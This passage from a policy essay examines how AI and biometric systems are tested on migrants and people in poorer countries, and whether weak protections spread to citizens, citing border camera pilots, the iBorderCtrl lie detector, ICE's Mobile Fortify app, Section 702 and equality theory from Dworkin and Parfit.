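Beta testing means giving an unfinished product to real users to find its faults. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply the term to companies that try out systems on people in poorer countries before using them at home. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They argue that it developed its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. They say it chose Nigeria and Kenya partly because their data protection laws were weak.

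The dates only partly support this. The Nigerian campaign came before the British referendum on leaving the EU and Donald Trump's first election, but Kenya voted in August 2017, after both. The firm also exaggerated what its tools could do, so the example is better evidence that it worked in places with few rules to restrain it than that it was rehearsing for elections elsewhere.

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues in *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024) that borders are testing grounds where officials have wide discretion, work in secret and rarely face a court. Her examples include robot dogs at the US-Mexico border and surveillance systems in Greek refugee camps. A migrant who objects to such technology may fear being turned away or losing an asylum claim. Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric surveillance, argues similarly that people who depend on humanitarian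 aid can't freely consent to biometric experiments, because they aren't in a position to refuse.

In *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, Fathallah (2026) argues that weak regulation allows authorities to test risky technology on migrants "in a manner that would not be permitted on citizens". She objects in particular that border authorities can record their tests in the non-public part of the EU's AI register.

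The secrecy objection is sound, but the AI Act protects migrants in these tests more than her account suggests. The Act generally requires informed consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems. Its exception for cases where asking would prevent the test applies to law enforcement and not to migration authorities. But a traveller at a border post may feel unable to refuse, and outsiders can't check how officials asked for consent if they don't know the test took place.

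### Who took part in the border trials

Until the 2025 border rule, US regulations allowed the government to collect biometrics from departing travellers only in pilot programmes and only from certain noncitizens, which made those noncitizens the test population.

In early pilots from 2004 to 2007, the Department of Homeland Security put fingerprint kiosks in 12 airports and two cruise ports. Only about 24% of the travellers covered by the requirement complied, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's 2020 proposal for the rule. Travellers had to find the kiosks themselves, and nothing happened to those who walked past.

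A later pilot covered people who were less free to ignore it. From December 2009 to September 2011, workers on temporary visas who had entered at San Luis or Douglas, Arizona, had to leave through a designated crossing and register at an outdoor kiosk. Participants had trouble understanding the requirements, and the desert climate made the kiosks unreliable. A seasonal worker who hopes for another visa next year has a strong reason to comply despite these problems.

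US Customs and Border Protection's *Test To Collect Biometric Information at the Otay Mesa Port-of-Entry* (2015) set out the terms of a test near San Diego. The agency required noncitizens crossing on foot to have their faces and irises photographed, but collected no biometrics from US citizens. It exempted children under 14, people over 79, many Canadian visitors, and diplomats. It kept the data for about a year in a separate database. The agency learned that light, temperature, clothing and inattentive travellers affected the cameras, and that the equipment needed shelter.

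The next table compares these trials with others at American and European borders.

| Trial | Who took part | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint kiosks, US airports and cruise ports, 2004–07 | Certain departing noncitizens | Compulsory, with no penalty |
| Outdoor kiosks, Arizona, 2009–11 | Workers on temporary visas | Compulsory |
| Face matching, Dulles airport, 2015 | US citizens and first-time visitors who needed no visa | Part of the passport check on arrival |
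| Smart Borders pilot, 12 European countries, 2015 | Non-EU citizens | Voluntary |
| Face and iris cameras, Otay Mesa, 2016 | Noncitizens on foot, with exemptions | Compulsory |
| Vehicle cameras, Anzalduas in Texas, 2018–19 | Drivers and passengers | Marked lanes to opt in or out |
| Digital travel credential, Finland, from 2023 | Adult Finnish citizens | Voluntary |
| Walk-through cameras, Progreso in Texas, 2026 | People leaving on foot | Citizens could opt out |

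The Dulles test doesn't fit the critics' account, because US Customs and Border Protection deliberately included US citizens. The agency already had fingerprints for most foreign visitors, but nothing similar for citizens and first-time visitors without visas. The Atlanta airport test in 2016, which became the basis for today's exit cameras, also included citizens, because it used passport application photographs. At Anzalduas, where the agency spent 152 days photographing people in moving vehicles, Defense Daily reported that drivers could choose a lane that was not part of the test.

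Progreso is the most recent case. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) reports that six companies demonstrated their technology at a government test facility in Maryland. The department chose three systems and had the vendors install them in a replica of the crossing before taking them to the bridge in spring 2026. Cameras there photographed people as they walked, even if they wore hats or sunglasses or carried umbrellas, with extra lighting after dark. One vendor, NEC, said its equipment captured thousands of faces a day. Signs in English and Spanish told US citizens that they could opt out.

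The companies paid their own costs and gained field experience for possible contracts. The border agency praised how well the cameras captured faces, but good capture doesn't show how often the matches were right. Global Entry members may also benefit from this kind of camera, since the agency wants walk-through capture for them too. Many of them are US citizens who never had to cross at Progreso.

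Congress ordered an exit system for noncitizens, which gives the agency a reasonable defence for testing it on them but doesn't explain why taking part had to be compulsory. In the same year as the Otay Mesa notice, eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large databases, ran a similar exercise with volunteers. Its leaflet for travellers, *Smart Borders Pilot* (2015), invited non-EU citizens to try the equipment at 17 crossing points. Its poster, *Testing the borders of the future* (2015), promised that the data would be deleted immediately after testing, though some countries could keep it for their own tests.

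US officials could reply that a test on volunteers shows whether a camera works but not whether it catches people who have overstayed, since those people won't volunteer. That is true, and it shows that the American pilots were also enforcement operations. The agency used them to document hundreds of people who had entered the country illegally, and it keeps those records for later decisions about admission. The cameras also led officers to a man wanted for aggravated sexual abuse of a minor. After a 2015 trial of handheld fingerprint readers at ten airports, the agency judged them too slow for every flight and kept them as an enforcement tool.

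Finland's pilot tested a digital passport that travellers might want because it speeds up border checks. Keesing Technologies reports that participation was voluntary and required a Finnish passport, although the pilot also tried a digital residence permit for people needing temporary protection. The American exit trials instead tested a control, and noncitizens had to take part. Two countries are too few to prove a pattern, but studies of test populations should consider what a trial offers people as well as who they are.

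### Who took the European lie detector test

The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. It included an animated border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of lying in their small facial movements. Critics often cite the project as an experiment on migrants, which oversimplifies what is known about who took part.

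AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* cites the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, who reviewed the published studies of the underlying software. The studies had fewer than 40 participants, most of them white Europeans. Meyer (2018) reported a success rate of 76%, which the project staff hoped to raise to 85%. With 40 participants, a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 89%.

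Even if the software really were 76% accurate, it would be little use for picking out liars at a border. If 10 of 1,000 travellers lied, and the software judged liars and honest people equally well, it would catch about eight liars and wrongly accuse about 238 honest travellers.

The project then ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. According to Meyer, the organisers planned to include only passengers who consented. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's official summary, says border officers from the three countries evaluated the system and calls the results promising. It does not give the number, nationality or legal status of the travellers. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at Hungary's border with Serbia. She answered truthfully, but it judged four of her 16 answers false.

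The early laboratory tests largely left out the people the system would have judged, rather than using migrants as a test population. This creates a different danger, because if the software had gone into use, it would have been applied to a large group of people from Africa and Asia for the first time when their entry to Europe was at stake.

The weak protection was in the oversight. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency to obtain the project's ethical and legal assessments. He reports that the agency admitted in court that it had not examined whether the methods were scientifically valid. The EU's highest court largely let the agency keep the documents secret to protect commercial interests. The documents Breyer did obtain were heavily redacted, including the sections on stigmatisation and false accusations. AlgorithmWatch later obtained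 several more, also incomplete.

The European Commission has described the lie detector as modest research. In *Parliamentary question*, Commissioner Johansson (2020) called it one of several components under study. One project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained describes a more ambitious aim of moving on to real products on the market.

In *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*, Bonini (2026) reported in August that liberal members of the European Parliament had complained that the EU was spending research money on lie detectors for questioning migrants. The migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, replied that the research helps member states meet their border obligations. His reply doesn't answer the scientific objection, because a tool that can't detect lies doesn't help states meet those obligations.

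In a related EU project, TRESPASS, the test population was people who were easy to film, whatever their legal status. AlgorithmWatch found that developers of the project's software for spotting "abnormal" walking had used videos of people filmed between 2009 and 2016, mostly in public places and in countries that included China and the United States. The largest collection showed more than 9,000 people, and nobody had asked for their consent.

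### Photographs in the benchmark

NIST tests facial recognition software on photographs that other agencies collected for their own purposes. In a 2019 Slate article, *The Government Is Using the Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont found that the pictures showed visa applicants (especially from Mexico), people under arrest, arrested people who had since died, and children in images of sexual abuse. These people had not agreed to help companies improve their products.

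The direct risk to the people pictured is small, because NIST scores the face recognition software and nobody uses the results to make decisions about them. NIST did release the photographs of dead arrestees to developers, but it keeps the main collections to itself. People in the pictures can also benefit from the tests. In 2019, NIST found that wrong matches were much more common for people born in some countries than in others, which it could measure because its foreign photographs were labeled with country of birth. If NIST had used only pictures of Americans, it might have missed these differences.

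Status still affected who was in the test. That study combined photographs from arrests, visas, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. It didn't use photographs from US passport applications, although the border camera compares citizens with those pictures. A visa applicant has little standing to object to a second use of a photograph, which fits the cost model. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI support the tests, and their work generates many of these pictures.

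If reusing visa applicants' photographs is as harmless as its defenders believe, the State Department could supply citizens' passport photographs on the same terms. Officials who think citizens would object should ask why a visa applicant's objection counts for less.

### The quarrel over the HIV trials

Doctors argued about double standards in research long before AI developers did. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV from roughly 25% to 8%. The treatment was expensive and required an intravenous drip during labour, so researchers began looking for a shorter course that poor countries could afford.

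Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe criticized those studies in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries* (1997). They counted 16 trials in developing countries, and in 15 of them some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drug. In both US trials they found, every woman had access to one. They argued that researchers could have avoided leaving any group untreated by comparing the short course with the full one, as the sixteenth trial did in Thailand. Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the placebo trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

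Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two American agencies that funded many of the trials, replied that most of these women would have received nothing outside the trial. A health ministry needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing, while a comparison with the full course would show whether it was worse. Ugandan researchers also objected to outsiders telling them they could not run trials on a Ugandan problem. In 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course cut transmission by about half, and researchers stopped giving placebos in similar trials. The result helped many mothers, though it didn't prove that a trial without placebos would have failed.

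Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, sided with the critics in *Double Standards in Medical Research in Developing Countries* (2004). She defines exploitation as the powerful using poor or dependent people for their own ends without giving them adequate benefits. By this definition, a trial in a poor country can be fair if it addresses a health problem people there have and they can get the treatment afterwards. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets similar conditions for research on vulnerable people.

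The defence of the HIV trials is much stronger than any defence of the lie detector. The women had the disease under study, their babies stood to gain, and the short course was meant for countries like theirs. Travellers gain nothing from a machine that checks their faces for signs of lying. The argument that people would otherwise have had nothing also fails at a border, because travellers would otherwise have had an ordinary interview.

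### A trial in Nairobi clinics

A recent AI trial meets Macklin's conditions better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), describes a test of AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes with a green, yellow or red signal.

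The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors rated a random sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients reported slightly better recovery, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The study had substantial safeguards. Clinicians made every decision, a Kenyan ethics committee approved the study, and patients without the tool received the clinic's normal care. Penda had already built an earlier version for its own use, so the clinics' need for the tool predated OpenAI's interest. The patients benefited from the care, and similar clinics can use the results.

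OpenAI also benefited, because it gained evidence it can show to hospitals in richer countries, and its employees helped write the study. A Kenyan patient harmed by a bad suggestion would probably have had less chance of compensation than an American one, so the payout part of the cost model was low here as well. The trial seems fair because of what Penda and its patients gained from it, but a promise of compensation for injury would have made it fairer.

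### When developers leave people out

Many companies release new AI products first in rich countries, where the paying customers are. Waymo started its driverless taxi service around Phoenix. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and reached the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions about privacy. The early users dealt with the first faults, and Europeans benefited from the delay their strict rules caused, although many of them probably saw it as a loss.

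The Bard launch is evidence against the claim that companies test mainly on the poor. It is still consistent with the cost model, because wealth and weak rules can both attract a company, and the United States is rich and has no general federal privacy law.

Strong protection can do harm if it keeps people out of trials. For decades doctors gave children medicines that companies had tested only on adults, and had to guess the doses. The US Congress responded with laws in 2002 and 2003 that rewarded companies for studying their drugs in children and let regulators require some of those studies. The latest version of the Declaration of Helsinki, from 2024, tells researchers to weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them.

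Less-protected groups can also become the test population for AI systems. The Otay Mesa test exempted children under 14 from the cameras, but since the 2025 rule the border agency may photograph noncitizens of any age. The agency says its own studies show the matching works well enough for young children, but this claim would be easier to trust if the agency published the error rates. A better approach would be a small trial with parents' consent, quick deletion of the photos and no consequences for the child.

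### How to tell weak protection from need

A trial in a poor country or at a border could be there for several reasons. The problem may be most common there, staff may cost less, or the law may ask for little. These reasons often occur together, so the location alone shows very little. Better evidence would come from five places:

- **Timing.** If trials move soon after one place tightens its rules, and the product and its users stay the same, the rules are the likely cause. Uber's case has this form.
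- **Site lists.** Researchers could compare the places a company considered with the places it chose, and check whether strict rules made a place less likely to be chosen after allowing for wages and local need.
- **Later use.** A company that tests in Kenya and then sells only in Germany was probably not responding to Kenyan need.
- **Internal documents.** Memos on site selection may mention liability or consent. Breyer's lawsuit shows how hard they are to get.
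- **Matched protections.** A company could offer people abroad the same consent, oversight and compensation as people at home.

The last of these also gives a rough measure. Suppose the company in the worked example would also save $100,000 on staff abroad. If it matches its home protections, it loses the $670,000 saving from weak rules but keeps the $100,000. If it still wants to go, cost or need is a sufficient reason. If it cancels the trial, weak protection was the main reason for going.

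Medicine has better data on this than AI does. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices in a public database, so researchers can track where trials take place. AI developers have no such general duty. The US border agency deserves some credit for publishing notices of tests like the one at Otay Mesa, which show who had to take part. The EU could do the same for border tests now in the closed part of its register, since smugglers would learn almost nothing from the number of travellers tested, their nationalities and how many refused.

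## Whether weak protections stay with the group they were made for

Critics of tiered safeguards often predict that weak protection written for one group will spread to people who used to have stronger protection. Once officials have tested a camera on foreign workers, they own the equipment and have trained the staff, so using it on citizens costs little more. The historian Alfred McCoy describes an early example of this spread in *Policing America's Empire* (2009). Ralph Van Deman, an American army officer, helped build a system for spying on Filipinos under US colonial rule. During the First World War he set up an army intelligence service in the United States, which spied on American radicals and trade unionists.

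Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, predicts the opposite in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a strict rule in one large market can raise standards everywhere, because companies find it cheaper to follow the rule worldwide than to make two versions of a product. This requires a market too big to abandon, regulators who can enforce the rule, customers who can't easily leave that market, and a product that is hard to split by country.

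Both predictions rely on one system being cheaper than two. They differ over whose rules the single system will follow.

### From visitors' fingerprints to citizens' faces

In January 2004 the Department of Homeland Security began taking fingerprints and photographs from foreigners who arrived at US airports on visas. Later that year it added visitors who didn't need visas, and in 2009 it added permanent residents. The programme didn't include US citizens until the airport face-matching tests of 2015 and 2016.

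A boarding gate typically has one camera for everybody. The cameras can't tell citizens from noncitizens as people walk up, so they often photograph everyone, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit, CBP to photograph all noncitizens at US borders*. As a result, citizens, who used to be outside the system, are now photographed unless they object, and fewer than three in a thousand do.

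In December 2019 reporters noticed that the agency was planning a rule that would let it require photographs of citizens too. Senator Edward Markey and civil liberties groups protested, and within days the agency said it had dropped the plan.

Citizens are now photographed too, but their pictures are not stored for 75 years. Their protections sometimes fail, however. The system may keep a citizen's picture for longer than 12 hours if it mistakes them for a foreigner or can't find a matching passport photograph. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that airline contractors were often unsure what to do when someone opted out.

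More than 20 years after the programme began, the agency still doesn't routinely fingerprint citizens on arrival. Taking prints is an extra step, so officers save time by skipping citizens, but at a camera gate, excluding citizens would take extra time.

### The border system on a phone

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has an app called Mobile Fortify that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints. An agent points a phone at someone and the app searches government records. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app in June 2025, based on leaked emails, and reported that its face matching runs on the system the government uses when people enter or leave the country.

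The app can search more than 200 million images, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance*. These images include passport and visa records and, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group, photographs from state driving licences. Federal agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a guide by Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that advises immigrants.

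When ICE scans faces on the street, citizens lose the protections they have at the airport. According to an internal government document described in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*, people may not decline a scan, and the government will store the pictures, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* adds that the government keeps pictures for that long even when the app finds no match, and that agents can attach a location to the record.

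| | Airport camera | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Can a citizen decline? | Yes | No |
| How long does the government keep a citizen's picture? | Up to 12 hours after confirming identity and citizenship | 15 years, about 11,000 times as long |
| Which photographs does it search? | Usually those of people on the same trip | More than 200 million images |

The expected number of wrong matches is roughly the number of photographs searched multiplied by the chance that any one comparison goes wrong. If that chance is one in 10 million, searching photographs of 300 passengers gives a wrong match about once in 33,000 scans, while searching 200 million images gives about 20 wrong matches every time. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but would also miss more correct matches. The border agency's low error rates are therefore a poor guide to how the same software performs on a pavement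 in Minneapolis.

404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony from a border official who said that agents scanned a woman they had detained in a raid and got two different names, both wrong. But ICE officials told lawmakers that a match was a "definitive" determination of status and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it, according to Representative Bennie Thompson, as cited by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

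A correct match from the app could get a citizen released sooner, because agents who stop someone without documents may otherwise hold that person until they can check fingerprints at an office. The agents also can't exempt citizens from the scan, since they use it to find out who is a citizen. But neither reason justifies keeping the picture for 15 years. The airport system learns a person's citizenship in the same way and then deletes the citizen's photograph.

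In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration operations there (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). They argue that when the department took its biometric tools into cities, it abandoned the limits it had accepted at the border, including citizens' right to opt out (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*). In July three US citizens and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued in California. The citizens allege that agents photographed, scanned or identified them while they were watching immigration operations (EPIC, *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry*, 2026).

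Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, ICE's privacy office approved the local version for three years based on existing paperwork. Lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify want a separate public privacy assessment.

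### How Americans' messages enter a foreign search

Agencies may aim Section 702 surveillance only at foreigners abroad, but it also collects Americans' messages. Suppose the National Security Agency targets the email address of an engineer in Ankara. An American email company must hand over the messages to and from that address. If the engineer's cousin in New Jersey writes to him, the agency gets those emails too. This is called incidental collection. The agency did not target the cousin, and no judge considered whether the government had grounds to read her messages.

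An analyst or an FBI agent can then search the stored messages for the cousin's name or address. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, with narrow exceptions, but it doesn't need a warrant.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the latest official counts:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
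|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for U.S. persons, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for U.S. persons, three other agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

These figures don't measure how many Americans have messages in the collection. They also don't measure how many Americans were searched for, since one person may have a phone number and several email addresses. The FBI's method can overstate the total because if a batch of 50 searches includes one American, the bureau counts all 50. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that supports a warrant rule, testified that the true number may be much higher because the FBI doesn't track all its searches.

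The FBI's copy of the collection covers only about 3% of the targets, or some 10,600 people and groups. They are the targets relevant to its open national security investigations, so their messages may be more likely than most to involve people in the United States.

Past searches show how a surveillance power meant for foreigners can be used on Americans. The Brennan Center lists improper searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This spread was partly reversible. Congress has since written stricter approval rules into law and, in 2024, barred the FBI from searching solely for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. The FBI made 119,383 searches in 2022, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the 2025 count is 94% lower.

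Meanwhile, the programme has grown on the foreign side. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to its permitted subjects. The surveillance court rejected the first application in February 2025 because two agencies' procedures didn't spell out the stricter standard for information about U.S. persons, then approved a corrected one in April. The court was protecting the boundary between the tiers, but each new target abroad may be in contact with Americans, whose messages would then be collected too.

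Defenders say that such a search collects no new information. CSIS's *Section 702*, from a Washington research institute, compares it to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully, and notes that the surveillance court has accepted this view four times. The comparison is weak in one respect, because taxpayers know they are sending the form to the government, while the cousin thought she was writing to someone in Ankara. In February 2025 a federal trial court in New York became the first to find that such searches can require a warrant, in a case against Agron Hasbajrami, who had been convicted on terrorism charges. The ruling did not exclude the government's evidence, and the case was on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

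Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but court orders issued before then stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Brennan Center calculates that this allows collection until March 17, 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to renew the power through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms and have long sought a warrant rule (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In mid-November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include it.

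*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that people abroad gain nothing if Congress adds only a warrant rule for searches about Americans. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Americans' anger about searches of their own messages would then have led to stronger protection for foreigners. Two senior senators have already suggested an executive order to fill the gap.

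### The Clearview settlement

The best American evidence for upward spread comes from Clearview AI, a face recognition company that copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, turned the faces into searchable templates, and sold access mainly to police. Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to get consent before collecting such face data. The law protects people regardless of citizenship and lets them sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per deliberate one.

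The ACLU sued Clearview in 2020 with several Illinois groups, including one that serves Latina immigrants. Although the suit relied on Illinois law, the May 2022 settlement bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database. Clearview also agreed to stop offering free trials to police officers without their superiors' knowledge.

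The deal had considerable limits, though. Clearview's lawyers said it didn't require the company to change its current business, because Clearview had already moved away from private customers. The company could still sell to police and federal agencies outside Illinois, and ICE has remained a customer. People in other states, such as neighbouring Indiana, got the deal's weaker protections but not the stronger ones, which applied only in Illinois. Those were a five-year ban on sales to state and local agencies there and a form residents can use to ask the company to block their faces from search results.

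Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview tens of millions of euros for using their residents' photographs. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputes their authority. Europe has the stronger law on paper, but the Illinois plaintiffs could sue in a court that Clearview couldn't ignore.

### One safeguard that travelled and one that didn't

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, uses software to estimate users' ages from their faces before they can chat, then limits whom they can talk to. In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator announced that Roblox would switch off chat for each user there until it had estimated their age, as part of meeting the country's binding safety codes. Roblox introduced the check in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands that December and extended it to every market where it offers chat in January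 2026.

This looks like Bradford's effect, but the Australian codes were only one of the pressures on Roblox. The company had already announced plans to check ages more widely, and several American states were suing it over child safety. A company that expects similar demands everywhere gains little from building a separate version for Australia.

X limited a protection on training data by region before its geoblock on Grok's images. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected that summer from users in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. It made no such promise to Americans or Brazilians, who had to opt out in their settings.

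### What pushes a rule up or down

A company will probably extend a safeguard to everyone if that costs less than running a separate version for the people entitled to it. Suppose a company has 40 million users outside the place that requires a safeguard, and a separate version costs $1 million a year. If the safeguard costs 10 cents per user in lost business, extending it costs $4 million, so the company will confine it. At 2 cents per user, extending it costs $800,000, so the company will apply it to everyone. On this reasoning, the safeguards that cost companies least are the most likely to be extended. Training data is valuable, which makes limits on its use expensive to extend, and X already had a good idea where its users lived, which made such limits easier to confine.

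Easy sorting can therefore hurt people outside a strict jurisdiction. It can help people in the better-protected group, because an agency that can easily identify them has less excuse for treating them like everyone else. For example, airport camera systems photograph citizens because it is inconvenient to separate them from other travelers first, but then delete their pictures because they are easy to pick out afterwards.

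The cost of sorting people explains why organisations choose a single rule, but not why some choose the strict one and others the weak one. That choice seems to depend on who can hold them accountable for the weak one. Roblox faced regulators and state governments, and Clearview faced plaintiffs with a claim to damages, but someone whom ICE scans in the street may never learn what the agency kept.

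Secrecy makes it harder even for citizens to challenge surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by American lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had collected their messages. By contrast, the border agency's plan to require photographs of citizens appeared in a public list of proposed rules, and the agency dropped it within a week of the news coverage.

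Shared databases make it easier for weak protections to spread to other groups because officials can reuse the records without building anything new. ICE didn't have to persuade citizens to enrol in Mobile Fortify, since many had already supplied a photograph for a passport. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine showing how information ICE holds on a person can also feed back into border screening. Limiting the collection of face images at airports does little if another agency can add a photograph of the same person taken on the street.

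### How much these cases can prove

These cases are a skewed sample, because journalists write about a border tool when it reaches citizens and rarely report that one has stayed at the border. If officials created 100 tiered rules and 10 of them spread, most of the published examples would come from those 10. The cases show that both kinds of spread happen and suggest how, but they can't show how often.

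Most of the downward examples also concern American security agencies, which have unusual secrecy and large shared databases, so these examples are a poor guide to what a chatbot company will do with its teen settings. Each upward example has several causes, and Clearview's commitments partly described what the company was already doing.

For a better test, researchers could list every status-based safeguard that a set of governments and companies adopted in, say, 2015, then record ten years later whether each had spread to groups with higher or lower legal status, stayed with its original group, or disappeared.

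## What equal treatment should mean

Better evidence about sorting errors, trials and the spread of weak rules would settle some disputes about tiered safeguards. But two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a visitor's photograph should get the same protection as a citizen's, because they mean different things by equality.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated two of these meanings in a 1976 article in The New York Review of Books. A right to equal treatment is a right to the same share of something, such as one vote each. A right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same concern and respect as anyone else, which can lead to different shares. Dworkin imagines a parent with one dose of a drug and two sick children. One is dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children the same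 chance at the dose, but it wouldn't show them equal concern. Dworkin concludes that treatment as an equal is the more basic right and only sometimes requires identical shares.

Dworkin was writing about Marco DeFunis, whom the University of Washington's law school had rejected with grades that would have got him in if he had belonged to one of the minorities it favoured. Dworkin thought the school could defend its policy because the community could reasonably expect to gain more than the rejected applicants lost, and no policy without a similar drawback would have produced about the same gain. He contrasted this with a school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double fees to pay for scholarships. That school could raise the same money by spreading the cost over everyone able to pay, so it has no good reason to burden those few.

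Dworkin's distinction explains how a company can give a 14-year-old a more restricted chatbot than a 40-year-old and still respect both. It doesn't settle which differences in treatment show equal concern. People who defend or attack tiered safeguards judge this by at least five standards, each of which has trouble with at least one case.

### Identical rules

The simplest standard is to give everyone a system affects the same safeguards. At a border camera, citizens, permanent residents and tourists would all have the same right to opt out, and their images would be kept for the same length of time. Outsiders can check whether a system meets this standard without judging anyone's reasons for treating groups differently. The system also doesn't have to sort people by legal status to decide which safeguards apply, which avoids sorting errors. Officials can't weaken safeguards for people who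 can't vote without weakening them for voters too.

But the US government could meet the standard by abolishing the citizens' opt-out and storing everyone's picture for 75 years, which would not help any visitors. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling down objection. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), he is inclined to support transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin. But he argues that people who think inequality is bad in itself must also accept that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted and give their eyes to nobody, and he expects many readers to find that impossible to believe.

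Egalitarians usually reply that they care about welfare as well as equality, so they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit (2012) answers that they must still see something good in doing so. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection rests on the doubtful assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is bad if the wicked end up happier than the good, even if no one is worse off as a result.

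Designers of safeguards don't need to resolve this dispute, because Parfit also describes a view that avoids it. On this view, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own may have a claim "to be raised up to the level of the others" without any claim that the others be made worse off. So a visitor's complaint about the camera remains justified until visitors get better protection, even if citizens lose their opt-out.

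Another argument for levelling down is that citizens who had to share a burden might vote to lift it for everyone. The border agency's 2019 plan to require photographs of citizens was a small test of this idea. Protests stopped the plan, but the agency went on to expand compulsory photographs for everyone else.

### A common minimum

Under a common minimum, everyone gets certain protections, and a state or company may give some groups more. This standard fits many people's complaints. A tourist who objects to a 75-year file on them would probably object even if Americans' files were kept as long. The standard never gives anyone a reason to take protection away, and people who disagree about how much citizenship should matter can accept it. David Miller and Thomas Nagel, for example, both defend favouring one's own citizens but also hold that a state must respect foreigners' basic rights.

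They would then have to agree on what the minimum contains. Existing laws and judgments suggest four candidates:

- Notice and a chance to respond. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a majority of six to three held that the Treasury should have heard the bank first. The bank could sue afterwards, but that was not enough because the order took effect at once.
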